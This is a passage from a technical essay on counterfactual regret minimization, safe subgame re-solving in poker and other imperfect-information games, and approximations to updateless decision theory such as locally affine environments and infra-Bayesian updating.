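CFR needs memory in proportion to the number of information sets, but in its basic form it goes through the whole game tree in every round. Zinkevich and colleagues reduced this work by drawing the cards at random in each round and updating only the information sets that those cards could reach. They tested this on two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, grouping similar hands to reduce the game to 1.65 × 10^12 states, of which each round visited only 18,496. After 2 billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the best opponent within the simplified game could win 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the resulting policy, compared with 750 thousandths from a player who always folds.

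The full game is far larger, with 3.16 × 10^17 states and 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, or 1.38 × 10^13 after removing symmetries. In 1997, Koller and Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. Bowling and colleagues announced in January 2015 that they had essentially solved this version. They used a variant called CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero so that an action with a bad record can be chosen again as soon as it proves useful. Compression reduced the storage needed from 262 terabytes to less than 11. A cluster of 200 computers, each with 24 processor cores, ran 1,579 rounds in 68.5 days, using about 900 core-years.

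The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, so a perfect opponent could win at most that much more than the game's value. The threshold was one thousandth because someone who played 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years could not reliably tell such a strategy from a perfect one. The computation also showed that the dealer's advantage is between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per game.

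The general regret bound could not have guaranteed this result, because it grows with the number of information sets and would require more than 10^25 rounds. The evidence for the solution comes from a separate calculation of how much a worst-case opponent could win. Bowling and colleagues used the strategy from the last round instead of the average strategy because they found it harder to exploit, although the proof covers only the average.

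### Sampling and neural networks

In larger games, even one pass through the tree may take too long. Monte Carlo CFR, which Lanctot and others introduced in 2009, explores only sampled parts of the tree in each round. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, versions of this method computed the blueprints, or overall strategies prepared in advance, for the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus. Pluribus played six-player poker, where low regret does not guarantee an equilibrium.

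Sampling makes estimates of counterfactual value noisy. Counterfactual value leaves out the probability of the player's own choices, but those choices affect how often ordinary play reaches an information set, so the program corrects for them by dividing each result by their probability. If the player's choices lead to a point one time in fifty and the player wins 2 there, the program records 100 on those occasions and zero otherwise. The average is right, but single results vary widely. *ESCHER* (2022) avoids the division by training a network to estimate the value of each full history.

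Neural networks can also replace the table of regrets. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, by Brown, Lerer and colleagues, trains networks to imitate CFR on the full game, so that designers don't have to group similar hands themselves, and reports strong results in large poker games. The reduction in computation and memory depends on the networks' estimates for situations not visited in training, and errors in those estimates weaken the link between local regret and the quality of the whole strategy. *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) addresses the theoretical risks of combining sampling with networks.

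### How to measure the limits

Doing well in matches is weak evidence that a program is close to the best policy. Bowling and colleagues tested older poker programs against a near-perfect strategy they had computed. The University of Alberta's 2009 program lost 18.9 thousandths of a big blind per game to it, compared with 22.5 for the 2008 program. But the 2009 program's exploitability, its loss to an opponent that plays best against it, was much higher, at 441 compared with 267. Its strategy was computed by solving a simplified game in separate fragments, which allowed more detail but gave no guarantee about the combined strategy.

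Better evidence would come from measuring exploitability exactly in larger and larger games, as programs visit a smaller share of each game tree. That would show how much of the tree an agent can skip, at least when it has perfect recall and one opponent.

Exploitability does not measure how well an agent coordinates with its teammates or its other selves. Testing this requires problems whose best policy is already known. An experimenter could build one from Tewolde and colleagues' clause game for a forgetful player by picking the winning answers first, then writing only clauses that those answers satisfy. The best policy then always wins, however large the game, while random answers win 7/8 of the time. A local method's score would show how much of the remaining 1/8 it can recover.

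## Whether a reached branch can be recomputed on its own

Unlike CFR, a chess program needs to search only the moves that could follow from the current position. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, trace this method back to a chess program that Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote in 1948. The method works because both players see the whole position, so what either would have done in other positions doesn't affect what can happen next.

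Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, explain that cutting a game with S states halfway to the end leaves an opening part, the trunk, and about √S subgames of about √S states each. If the game has a trillion states, a program that works on one part at a time needs memory for only about a million. Researchers solved checkers this way in 2007, eight years before limit hold'em, although checkers has far more states.

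### The coin game

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a simple game to show why the method can fail when information is hidden. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. She can sell it, which earns her 0.5 if it is heads and −0.5 if it is tails, or she can play. If she plays, player 2 guesses heads or tails. She loses 1 if the guess is right and gains 1 if it is wrong. Player 2's payoff is always the negative of hers.

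If player 2 guesses heads with probability q, playing is worth 1 − 2q to player 1 when she holds heads and 2q − 1 when she holds tails. To make sure that playing is never better for her than selling, he needs

1 − 2q ≤ 0.5 and 2q − 1 ≤ −0.5

The left condition requires q to be at least 1/4 and the right one at most 1/4, so he should guess heads a quarter of the time. Player 1 then averages zero whatever she does. If he always guesses heads, she sells heads for 0.5 and plays tails for 1, which averages 0.75. If he always guesses tails, she averages 0.25.

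With the sale prices swapped, so that heads sells for −0.5 and tails for 0.5, player 2 should guess heads three quarters of the time. The part of the game where he guesses has not changed, so his best strategy there depends on what player 1 could have earned by selling, even though he knows she did not sell.

Player 2 cannot work out how to guess just by updating on player 1's decision to play. In equilibrium she plays equally often with heads and with tails, so after updating he thinks the two sides are equally likely, and every way of guessing breaks even. Always guessing heads looks as good as anything else, but she can average 0.75 against it once she adapts. Burch and colleagues make the same point with rock-paper-scissors. If the first player secretly picks at random, the second may as well always choose rock, but the first player could then switch to paper.

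Branch-by-branch calculation fails here because player 2's way of guessing determines when player 1 will play.

### Taking the past as given

Programs for large games usually start from a blueprint and improve the part they reach during play, which is known as re-solving or subgame solving. The simplest version takes the probability of each possible starting position from the blueprint, treats these probabilities as fixed, and finds the best strategy from there. This is correct for an agent planning from its belief state in a POMDP, but researchers call it unsafe in games with hidden information.

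Brown and Sandholm give a deliberately poor blueprint for the coin game. Player 1 plays 3/4 of the time with heads and 1/2 of the time with tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which pays player 1 the same as a wrong guess. When player 1 plays, the coin is heads with probability (3/8)/(3/8 + 1/4) = 60 percent, so under unsafe re-solving player 2 always guesses heads.

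Always guessing heads is a good reply if player 1 follows the blueprint, since it reduces her average earnings from playing by 0.25. But if she adapts, it makes player 2 worse off. She can average at most 0.5 against the blueprint, by selling heads for 0.5 and playing tails for 0.5, but she can average 0.75 against a player who always guesses heads.

Burch and colleagues measured the effect in Leduc hold'em. They computed a nearly exact equilibrium, discarded the strategies for everything after the first betting round, and re-solved those parts as needed. With unsafe re-solving, an opponent could win about 0.080 chips per hand, however long the program ran. With their proposed method, this loss shrank toward zero as the program ran longer.

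### Keeping promises to the other branches

Their method adds a choice for the opponent at the start of the subgame. For each hand it might hold, the opponent can either enter the subgame or leave and collect a fixed payoff, equal to the most it could have earned with that hand against the blueprint. The program solves this enlarged game, called a gadget game, and plays its own part of the solution. Because the program can always play the blueprint, it can keep the opponent from earning more than the payoffs for leaving. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes the added choice as letting the opponent hypothetically select any strategy in the past.

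Burch and colleagues proved that this is safe, meaning that the program becomes no easier to exploit. Suppose that, with every hand, the opponent can earn no more in the subgame than it could against the blueprint. Then no option at its last decision before the subgame is worth more than it was, so the opponent can earn no more from that decision either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier decision, back to the start of the game.

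In the coin game, the exit payoffs are 0 for heads and 0.5 for tails. If player 2 never forfeits, the probability q that he guesses heads must satisfy 1 − 2q ≤ 0 and 2q − 1 ≤ 0.5, so q can be anything from 1/2 to 3/4. These conditions rule out always guessing heads, but the blueprint also satisfies them, so re-solving may bring no improvement.

The program updates on only part of its evidence, because the gadget game weights the starting positions by the probabilities that chance and the program itself contributed and leaves out the opponent's choices, as CFR does when it computes counterfactual values. According to *Student of Games* (2021), the only information safe re-solving needs about the rest of the game is the program's own probabilities of holding each hand at this point and the opponent's counterfactual values. Burch and colleagues estimated that they could solve limit hold'em this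 way in under 16 gigabytes, compared with over 200 terabytes for storing a complete strategy, although the calculation would have taken too long.

Maxmargin solving, which Matej Moravčík and colleagues introduced in 2016, looks for the strategy that maximizes the smallest margin, where a hand's margin is its exit payoff minus what the opponent can earn by entering with it. In the coin game the margins are 2q − 1 for heads and 1.5 − 2q for tails, so the smallest margin is largest at q = 5/8, where both are 0.25.

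Reach solving, which Brown and Sandholm added, also considers what the opponent gave up to reach the branch. Against the blueprint, player 1 earns 0 by playing with heads, when she could have sold for 0.5. Player 2 can therefore raise her exit payoff for heads to 0.5, because even then she gains nothing by playing instead of selling. He can then guess heads as rarely as 1/4 of the time, which is the best strategy, although maximizing the smallest margin still picks 1/2.

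Brown and Sandholm call the 0.5 a gift, and player 2 must not use it twice. Suppose that after player 1 decides to play, a public coin toss sends the players to one of two identical guessing games. If player 2 expects to re-solve only one of them, he can always guess tails there. If player 1 has heads, she would then earn 1 in that game and 0 in the other, an average of 0.5, the same as selling. But if he guesses tails in whichever game he reaches, she earns 1 in both and should never sell heads. An agent that recomputes whichever branch it reaches is in effect recomputing every branch, so the branches have to share the gift. The gift may also be smaller if player 2 would recompute his play after a sale, so Brown and Sandholm use a lower bound on it.

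The table lists the results for the coin game. The figures for reach solving and for exact payoffs follow from the same arithmetic.

| How player 2 chooses | Chance of guessing heads | Most player 1 can average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 (forfeits 1/4 of the time) | 0.5 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 1 | 0.75 |
| Re-solving with exit payoffs | 1/2 to 3/4, or the blueprint | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 0.375 |
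| Reach solving with maxmargin | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Exit payoffs taken from the best strategy | 1/4 | 0 |

The exit payoffs in the last row are what player 1 would earn against the best strategy, 0.5 for heads and −0.5 for tails. Only q = 1/4 satisfies both, so player 2 can recover the best strategy knowing only these two payoffs from it.

### Exploitability in poker

Those numbers may be much easier to estimate than the strategy. Brown and Sandholm solved a cut-down form of no-limit hold'em in which the second player wins 37 thousandths of a big blind per hand with perfect play. Solving a simplified version 0.02 percent as large gave a first-player strategy that a perfect opponent could beat by 112, but its estimate of the second player's winnings was 35. They also proved that maxmargin solving with estimated exit payoffs produces a strategy whose exploitability is within twice the largest estimation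 error of the lowest that re-solving can achieve. Using estimates gives up the guarantee of doing no worse than the blueprint.

They tested these methods on nine blueprints for cut-down poker games. The blueprints grouped similar hands, and fewer groups gave a cruder strategy. The table reports exploitability for three of the nine, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Method | Large flop game, 200 groups | Large flop game, 30,000 groups | Turn game, 20,000 groups |
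|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 65.6 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Re-solving with exit payoffs | 179.6 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach solving with maxmargin | 134.0 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Estimated exit payoffs | 52.6 | 30.1 | 76.4 |
| Estimates, reach solving and uncertainty | 49.3 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe re-solving did surprisingly well in eight of the nine tests, where it was less exploitable than both the blueprint and every method that guarantees safety. In the small flop game with 30,000 groups, it reduced exploitability from 9.1 to 0.55, the lowest of any method. In the ninth test, it made the program almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint. This failure came with the most detailed of the three blueprints for that game, so a program using the method can't tell whether re-solving will help or hurt.

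The last row treats exit payoffs as uncertain. Suppose the estimates are 1 for one hand and 10 for another. Strict re-solving chooses a strategy that holds the opponent to 0.99 and 9.99 over one that holds the opponent to 1.01 and 0, because 1.01 exceeds the first estimate by 0.01. If the estimates could easily be off by that much, the second strategy is clearly better. Brown and Sandholm therefore draw the exit payoffs from a distribution around each estimate. An agent whose commitments rest on rough calculations has the same reason not to treat them as exact.

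Burch and colleagues also found that unsafe re-solving can win slightly more against the expected opponent. A perfect opponent could beat their simplified Leduc strategy by 0.382 chips per hand. Their safe method reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while it was 0.39 with the unsafe method. But against the original simplified strategy, the unsafe method won about 0.004 chips per hand more. They suggest using the unsafe method only with reliable information about how the opponent played earlier.

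Re-solving also helps when an opponent does something that the blueprint left out. A program that has planned only for certain bet sizes could treat a $101 bet as a $100 bet. Nested solving instead adds the actual bet to the game and re-solves from there, and does so again for each new unplanned bet. In a test where one player's blueprint left out bets of three quarters of the pot, rounding to a planned bet left that player exploitable for 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The nested methods reduced this to between 119 and 150.

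### Programs that search during play

DeepStack, which Moravčík and colleagues published in 2017, re-solved at every decision in two-player no-limit hold'em and used neural networks to estimate values further ahead. Brown and Sandholm's Libratus used a blueprint for the first two betting rounds and nested solving after that. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four top specialists and won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Their Pluribus played six-player poker in 2019. ReBeL, which Brown and others published in 2020, combined search with learning from self-play.

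Poker suits these methods because it has little hidden information. Safe re-solving must include every position that a player thinks possible, or thinks the other player might think possible, and so on. In two-player hold'em, this set has at most about 1.6 million combinations of hands. In Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, Zhang and Sandholm calculate that it can reach 10^18 positions. In one of their examples, nine levels of "I think that you think" connect two quite different positions, each reached after two moves by both sides. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) distinguishes methods that consider the full set from "knowledge-limited" ones that consider only part of it.

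Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro is knowledge-limited. It lists the positions consistent with what it has seen, usually no more than a million, and samples up to a few hundred. It then builds a game tree around them, using its search from the previous move as the blueprint. Obscuro drops a position if it knows the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled that position out. This gives up safety in the worst case, and there is a known example in which an earlier version of the method plays worse than the blueprint. Running on ordinary consumer hardware, Obscuro still beat the top-ranked human 16–4 and won 97 of 100 games against other players.

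One test of Obscuro is relevant to how much an agent can ignore. The program recomputes its strategy in some positions that it can rule out, because the opponent may still consider them possible. In 1,000 games, a copy that kept its old strategy in those positions scored only 42 percent against the full version.

In the board game Stratego, each player hides the identity of 40 pieces, which can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that beat four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Before each move, Ataraxos samples arrangements of the hidden pieces from a network trained on its own games. It plays each candidate move forward from these samples, then shifts its trained policy toward the moves that did well, for the current decision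 only.

This search resembles unsafe re-solving in that it uses no exit payoffs and its beliefs assume that the opponent plays as the program would. A penalty for moving far from the trained policy seems to partly serve as a safety constraint. Search with the penalty raised the program's rating from 2095 to 2218, while search without it lowered the rating to 1733. Sokota and colleagues explain that, without the penalty, the search fits quirks of the trained network that other opponents don't share.

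Other recent work uses both approaches. *Game of Thought* (2026) applies maxmargin re-solving to information seeking by language models and reports an improvement over unsafe versions in preliminary tests. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) instead trains one network by self-play for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Such a network is close to a policy chosen in advance and compressed to fit in memory.

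### More than two players

The proof of safety needs two players with opposite interests, because then the program cannot lose more than the opponent can gain. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives a three-player example where the proof fails. At first everyone earns zero and nobody can do better by changing only their own action. The first player then switches to an action that takes 1 from the second player and gives it to the third, while still earning zero itself. The second player can avoid the loss by changing its own action, which leaves the first player with −1 and the gain with the third player, who has no decision to make. The second player's best payoff is still zero, so its exit payoff does not reveal the first player's loss.

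Li and Huang measure harm by the most any player could gain by changing only their own strategy. In toy poker games with three to six players, re-solving without a check raised this amount beyond a small tolerance in 12 to 100 percent of cases. In three-player games, using the standard exit payoffs reduced the share to 29 percent in Kuhn poker and 2 percent in Leduc.

They prove an upper limit on the increase, and a program can calculate this limit after re-solving. If the limit is too high, the program discards the new strategy and keeps the blueprint. In their tests this rule accepted no harmful changes, but it also rejected 59 percent of the standard updates in Kuhn poker and 14 percent in Leduc. With six players the check took 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes for the re-solving.

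### A method for approximating updateless choice

Researchers developed re-solving for games, so applying it to updateless choice is an interpretation. It suggests that an agent could update on the branch it has reached and plan afresh there, as long as its promises to unreached branches constrain the new plan. The agent would need to know only the limits that the rest of its policy places on its choices there, without remembering or recomputing the rest of the policy.

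In the virus blackmail case, the blackmailer's exit payoff is zero, which is what he gets if he never releases the virus. Once the virus is out, the agent can consider any response that leaves him no better off for having released it. It can decide on the spot whether to isolate its computers or hire engineers to remove the virus, but it can't pay him. In counterfactual mugging, the agent would have to give Omega its $10 and could choose only which account the money comes from. The method saves almost no computation there because so little is left to decide. It saves more when a branch involves many decisions and the promise restricts only a few of them.

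In poker, the agent gets its constraints from a blueprint that took a great deal of computation. In the coin game, the poor blueprint's exit payoffs allow strategies that still lose 0.5 on average, while accurate payoffs lead to the best strategy. An agent that relaxes a promise slightly in each of many branches can also break it overall, as player 2 does when he uses the same gift twice.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to these cases. The virus harms both the blackmailer and the agent, so limiting what he can gain does not limit what the agent can lose. If he releases it by mistake, an agent that refuses to pay still suffers the damage. Omega is not an opponent, and we can't infer what the agent receives on tails from what Omega gains on heads. The agent would need constraints on its own value in the other branches, which the safety theorems for two-player zero-sum games do not provide.

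## What happens when the world responds to the whole policy

An agent facing Omega therefore needs some other way to work out how its choice on one branch affects what it receives on the others. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) looks for a way that an agent with limited computing power could use. The work is a sequence of posts by this pseudonymous researcher on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

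Such effects don't require a perfect predictor. In some party games, one player is secretly a werewolf and the others try to find out who. How a player behaves when he is innocent affects how he does when he is the werewolf. If he says which side he is on whenever he is innocent, his silence will give him away when he is the werewolf, so he may always refuse to say.

### A table with every policy in it

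As before, there are n steps, a finite set of observations O and a finite set of actions A. The setting now also includes a function e, where e(o | h, π) is the probability that observation o comes next, given the history h so far and the agent's whole policy π. In a POMDP, this probability depends only on what the agent has done and seen. Here it may depend on any entry in the policy, including entries for histories the agent never reaches. Multiplying these probabilities along a complete history gives the probability of that history, and the policy's ex ante value is then calculated as usual.

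UDT 1.1 calculates this value for every policy and picks the policy with the highest value. Diffractor estimates that this takes about |A|^(|O|^n) evaluations, which is doubly exponential in the number of steps.

The description of the world is just as large. With two actions, two observations and three steps, there are seven histories and 128 policies, so the table for e has 7 × 128 = 896 rows, each listing the probabilities of the next observation. If those probabilities depended only on past observations and actions, 42 rows would be enough. With ten steps, the smaller table has 699,050 rows, and the table covering every policy has 1,023 × 2^1023, a number with 311 digits.

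Checking every policy is fast relative to the size of that table, which already has 1,023 rows for each policy. Getting the table is the hard part. Diffractor points out that UDT 1.1 uses an enormous amount of information about its world, and that this information is given at the start of the problem with no explanation of where it came from.

No shortcut works in every such world, either. For any policy, one can construct a world that gives a good outcome if the agent follows exactly that policy and a terrible outcome otherwise. Suppose an agent can learn how good a policy is only by evaluating it. It can choose the order in which it tries the policies, but each failure rules out only the policy it tried. After 100 failures among the 128 policies, any of the other 28 could still be the good one. The agent needs 127 evaluations in the worst case and about 64 on average.

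This argument assumes that the agent has no shorter description of the world. If someone tells it that the world rewards those who always pay, it can infer the best policy directly. But a short description isn't always enough, because the earlier puzzle in which a predictor checks an agent's answers against a list of clauses can be stated briefly and is still NP-complete.

In learning theory, too, narrowing the possibilities can make a problem much easier. Suppose an agent must learn an unknown yes-or-no function of 20 bits. If any function is possible, it has to see about a million examples, one for each combination of bits. If it knows that the function just returns one of the bits or its opposite, there are only 40 candidates, and six well-chosen examples are enough. Diffractor says progress on updateless choice has been slow because theorists have tried to handle every possible world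 at once, and predicts that any prior with good results will put most of its weight on a much narrower class.

### Influences that add up

The class Diffractor proposes consists of locally affine environments. Suppose there are two actions and two observations, each numbered 0 and 1, and let p(g) be the chance that the agent takes action 1 at history g. In a locally affine environment, the chance that observation 1 comes after history h is

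P(1 | h) = c_h + Σ_g m_h(g) × p(g)

where c_h and m_h(g) are fixed numbers. Changing the agent's response at g therefore shifts the chance by the same amount whatever the agent does elsewhere.

Suppose Omega predicts correctly only 75 percent of the time. An agent that pays on heads with probability p then receives the $100 on tails with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, which has the required form. The earlier puzzle of the red and blue rooms does not have this form. If the agent presses the first button with probability p in one room and q in the other, it presses different buttons in the two rooms with probability p + q − 2pq, so the effect of changing p depends on q.

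Under this restriction, the agent only needs to know how each response affects the observation after each history, rather than the effect of every policy. Diffractor estimates that this description takes about |A||O|^(2n+1) numbers. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, that is about 4 million, compared with 2^1035 by the same kind of estimate for the unrestricted case. The description still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

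The strong version of the definition requires the formula to give a valid probability for every policy. The weaker version drops this requirement, so its formula can approximate almost any world whose probabilities vary smoothly with the policy. The agent starts from the policy it expects to follow and calculates how small changes to that policy affect the probabilities, much as a tangent line approximates a curve near one point.

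The approximation can be poor further away. Suppose a world rewards the agent only if it answers yes at all seven decision points, so the chance of the reward is the product of the seven probabilities of answering yes. Starting from the policy of always answering yes, switching any one answer to no lowers the chance from 1 to 0. Adding the separate effects of two switches gives a predicted chance of −1, when the true chance is 0.

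### Which branch governs a decision

The absolute value of m_h(g) is the influence of the agent's response at g on what follows h. Diffractor calls the set of these values for a given h the influence measure of h. An influence of 0.03 means switching the action at g changes the chance of the next observation after h by three percentage points.

In the strong version, the influences on any one observation add up to at most 1. One policy can take action 1 wherever m_h(g) is positive and action 0 elsewhere, and another can do the reverse. The observation's probabilities under these two policies differ by the sum of all the influences, and two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. A world that rewards one exact policy breaks this limit. In the example with seven answers, each answer has an influence of 1, for a total of 7.

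Diffractor uses influence to judge whether an action matters mainly for its own branch or for others. Let μ(g) be the probability of reaching the current branch g under the policy the agent expects to follow. If μ(g) is much larger than the action's influence on the first observation, the agent can mostly focus on making the current branch go well. If the influence is larger, the action's effect on the first observation is likely to matter more than its effect on the current branch.

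Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem shows how the test works. A traveler is stranded in the desert, and a driver who reads faces will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $10,000 on arrival. If she reads faces perfectly, his choice in town has an influence of 1 on whether he gets a ride, which is at least as large as the probability of anything he does in town. If she reads faces so badly that she takes him with probability 0.5 when he wouldn't pay and 0.51 when he would, the influence is only 0.01. He still reaches town about half the time, so the test suggests that he should ignore the influence.

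Whether that is right depends on how much the ride is worth. Being willing to pay costs him 0.51 × $10,000 = $5,100 on average and gains him one percent of the ride's value. If the ride is worth $100,000, he gains $1,000 and should refuse to pay. If it is worth $1 million, he gains $10,000 and should pay. Diffractor offers the comparison only as an approximation.

Influence measures also give a precise form to the worry that an updateless agent will follow its earliest and least informed plans forever. Suppose the influences on the first observation add up to at most 1. At each history g the agent passes through, divide the influence by μ(g). Since the agent reaches g with probability μ(g), the expected total of these ratios is

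Σ_g μ(g) × |m(g)| / μ(g) = Σ_g |m(g)| ≤ 1

The effect on the first observation outweighs the agent's own branch only where the ratio exceeds 1, so the agent should expect this to happen at most once.

The guarantee holds only on average over the prior, so on a history with very low prior probability, the agent may keep deferring to its first self. It also covers only one observation at a time. Each later observation has its own allowance, weighted by its probability, so the allowances can add up over a long life. Diffractor suggests a stronger requirement, that along every infinite history the average ratio for any given observation should shrink to zero.

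### The Surprise Game

Even when every chance is affine, utility may not be. In the Surprise Game, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if the monster is prepared. The chance that the monster is prepared equals the agent's chance p of choosing to fight. The expected utility is

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

This is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. Always playing safe gives 1/2, and always fighting gives 0. An agent that compares only the two actions therefore plays safe and misses the extra 1/16.

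An agent that can choose p directly finds the best policy here, because it has only one response to set. With two responses, one-at-a-time optimization can fail badly. Suppose the agent meets the monster on either a sunny or a rainy day, with equal probability, and fights with probability p on sunny days and q on rainy ones. The monster's readiness on each kind of day equals the agent's chance of fighting on the other kind. The expected utility is

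0.5 + 0.25p + 0.25q − pq

The best policy is to fight on one kind of day and never on the other, which is worth 0.75. Fighting more on sunny days helps only if q, the probability of fighting on the other kind of day, is below 1/4. An agent that expects to fight half the time on the other kind of day plays safe on both and gets 0.5. An agent that expects always to play safe on the other kind of day fights on both and gets 0. Local affineness makes the world much shorter to describe, but UDT 1.0 can still choose a suboptimal policy in it.

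Learning by trial and error can also miss the best policy. In 2021 James Bell and others proved that learners which estimate the value of each action can settle only on ratifiable policies, meaning policies whose actions look best to an agent that expects to follow them. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, cite this as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. In the original Surprise Game, the only ratifiable policy is p = 1/2, because fighting then wins half the time, which makes it worth the same as playing safe. This policy gives 0.5, no better than never fighting.

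### Climbing instead of searching

Diffractor aims for a good policy instead of the best one. The agent starts from its best guess at its own policy and improves it by gradient ascent on its ex ante value, as a forgetful agent can. In the Surprise Game, the slope is 0.5 − 2p, so the ascent ends at p = 1/4 from any starting point.

In the version with two kinds of day, the outcome depends on where p and q start. If they start exactly equal, both move to 1/4 and stay there, for a value of 9/16. If they differ even slightly, the difference grows as the agent climbs, and the agent ends up at the best policy, worth 0.75. Random noise would be enough to create that difference.

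In the button problem, however, an agent that starts with less than a one-third chance of pressing green on each try climbs to pressing red on both. Diffractor hopes this will be rare in practice because policies have many dimensions and gradient methods work well on neural networks with many parameters, but the comparison with neural networks is only an analogy. Extra dimensions help an agent escape a bad policy only if the responses they represent interact usefully. For example, ten separate button problems have twenty dimensions, and the agent still gets stuck in each one that starts near red.

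The slope may also be too small to follow. Suppose a world rewards the agent only if it takes the right action at all 1,023 histories of a ten-step problem, and the agent starts by choosing at random. Changing its response at one history changes its chance of reward by about 2^-1022.

A simpler version of the method calculates the slope once and then takes the action it favors, without randomizing. In the Surprise Game, the agent fights if it thinks its chance of fighting is below 1/4 and otherwise plays safe. An estimate that stayed at 0.1 would be wrong because the agent would always fight, and one that stayed at 0.4 would be wrong because the agent would never fight. If the agent learns to predict itself well, its estimate has to hover around 1/4, and it fights about a quarter of the time. This works only if the monster can't predict the agent's individual choices any better than the agent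 can, since a monster that could work out each estimate exactly would be ready for every fight.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give stronger support for the link between slopes and ordinary decisions. They study causal decision theory (CDT), which judges an act only by its effects. Their main example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box or both the box and $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the box if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000. CDT recommends taking both, since the choice can't change what is already in the box.

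But perhaps the agent should consider that it might be a simulation the predictor is running to make its prediction. If it gives this a probability of one half, taking only the closed box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Cooper and colleagues extend this to any part of the world that depends smoothly on the agent's policy, whether or not it contains a simulation. The agent divides its belief about where it is among these parts, weighting each by how often it occurs times how strongly it responds. They prove that CDT with these beliefs recommends no change to a policy exactly when no small shift toward any action would raise the policy's ex ante value.

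In the Surprise Game, the agent is then either choosing whether to fight or, if a fight happens, determining the monster's readiness. At p = 1/4, these possibilities have weights of 1 and 1/4, which give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. In the first case, fighting gains 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. In the second, choosing to fight makes the monster ready and loses 1. The expected gain of 0.8 × 0.25 equals the expected loss of 0.2 × 1, so the agent has no reason to change.

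If the world's response depends smoothly on the policy, the best policy always passes this test, though much worse ones may pass too, as with forgetful agents. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the world may respond in jumps, there are problems where CDT rejects the best policy under every reasonable theory of where the agent might be. They call a theory reasonable, roughly, if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in situations that cannot occur.

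### Carrying the other branches forward

An agent that climbs this way still needs to know how each of its responses affects every other history. Diffractor simplifies this with an idea from infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed with the researcher Vanessa Kosoy. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of possible worlds without assigning probabilities to them and judges each policy by its value in the worst one. The worst world can depend on the policy, so the set can represent a world that responds to the agent's plans.

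Ordinary updating can make an agent that chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected payoff change its mind. Suppose the agent will see a fair coin toss and must choose A or B if it lands heads. In world 1, tails pays 10, and on heads A pays 0 and B pays 4. In world 2, tails pays nothing, and on heads A pays 6 and B pays 4. Before the toss, A has an expected payoff of 5 in world 1 and 3 in world 2, while B has 7 and 2. The worst case is 3 for A and 2 for B, so the agent plans to choose A. But if it ignores the tails payoffs once the coin lands heads, the worst case is 0 for A and 4 for B, so it switches to B.

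The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping two extra numbers for each world. One is the probability λ of reaching the present situation, and the other is b, the part of the expected utility that comes from not reaching it. The agent then evaluates

λ × (expected utility from here) + b

In the example, λ is 1/2 in both worlds, and b is 5 in world 1 and 0 in world 2. The worst values are again 3 for A and 2 for B, so the agent keeps to its plan.

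To compute b exactly, the agent must know what it would have done on the other branches, but not what it will do from here on. Diffractor proposes that the agent instead estimate the effect on expected utility directly. For example, someone may know from experience that never revealing secrets works out well overall, without knowing which situations benefit. Diffractor calculates that this reduces the description from about |A||O|^(2n) numbers to about |A||O|^n. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, the count falls from about 2 million to about 2,000. These numbers summarize the rest of the tree, as the exit payoffs do in poker. If the agent could also sort future situations into a modest number of similar groups, the description would grow only polynomially, but Diffractor doesn't know a principled way to do this.

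Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, which stores a finite list of such worlds and updates each of them. It takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Where probabilities are unknown, its worst results are better than those of standard learning agents. The tests don't involve a sequence of changing states, so they don't measure how the amount of computation grows with the horizon.

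### Four kinds of effect

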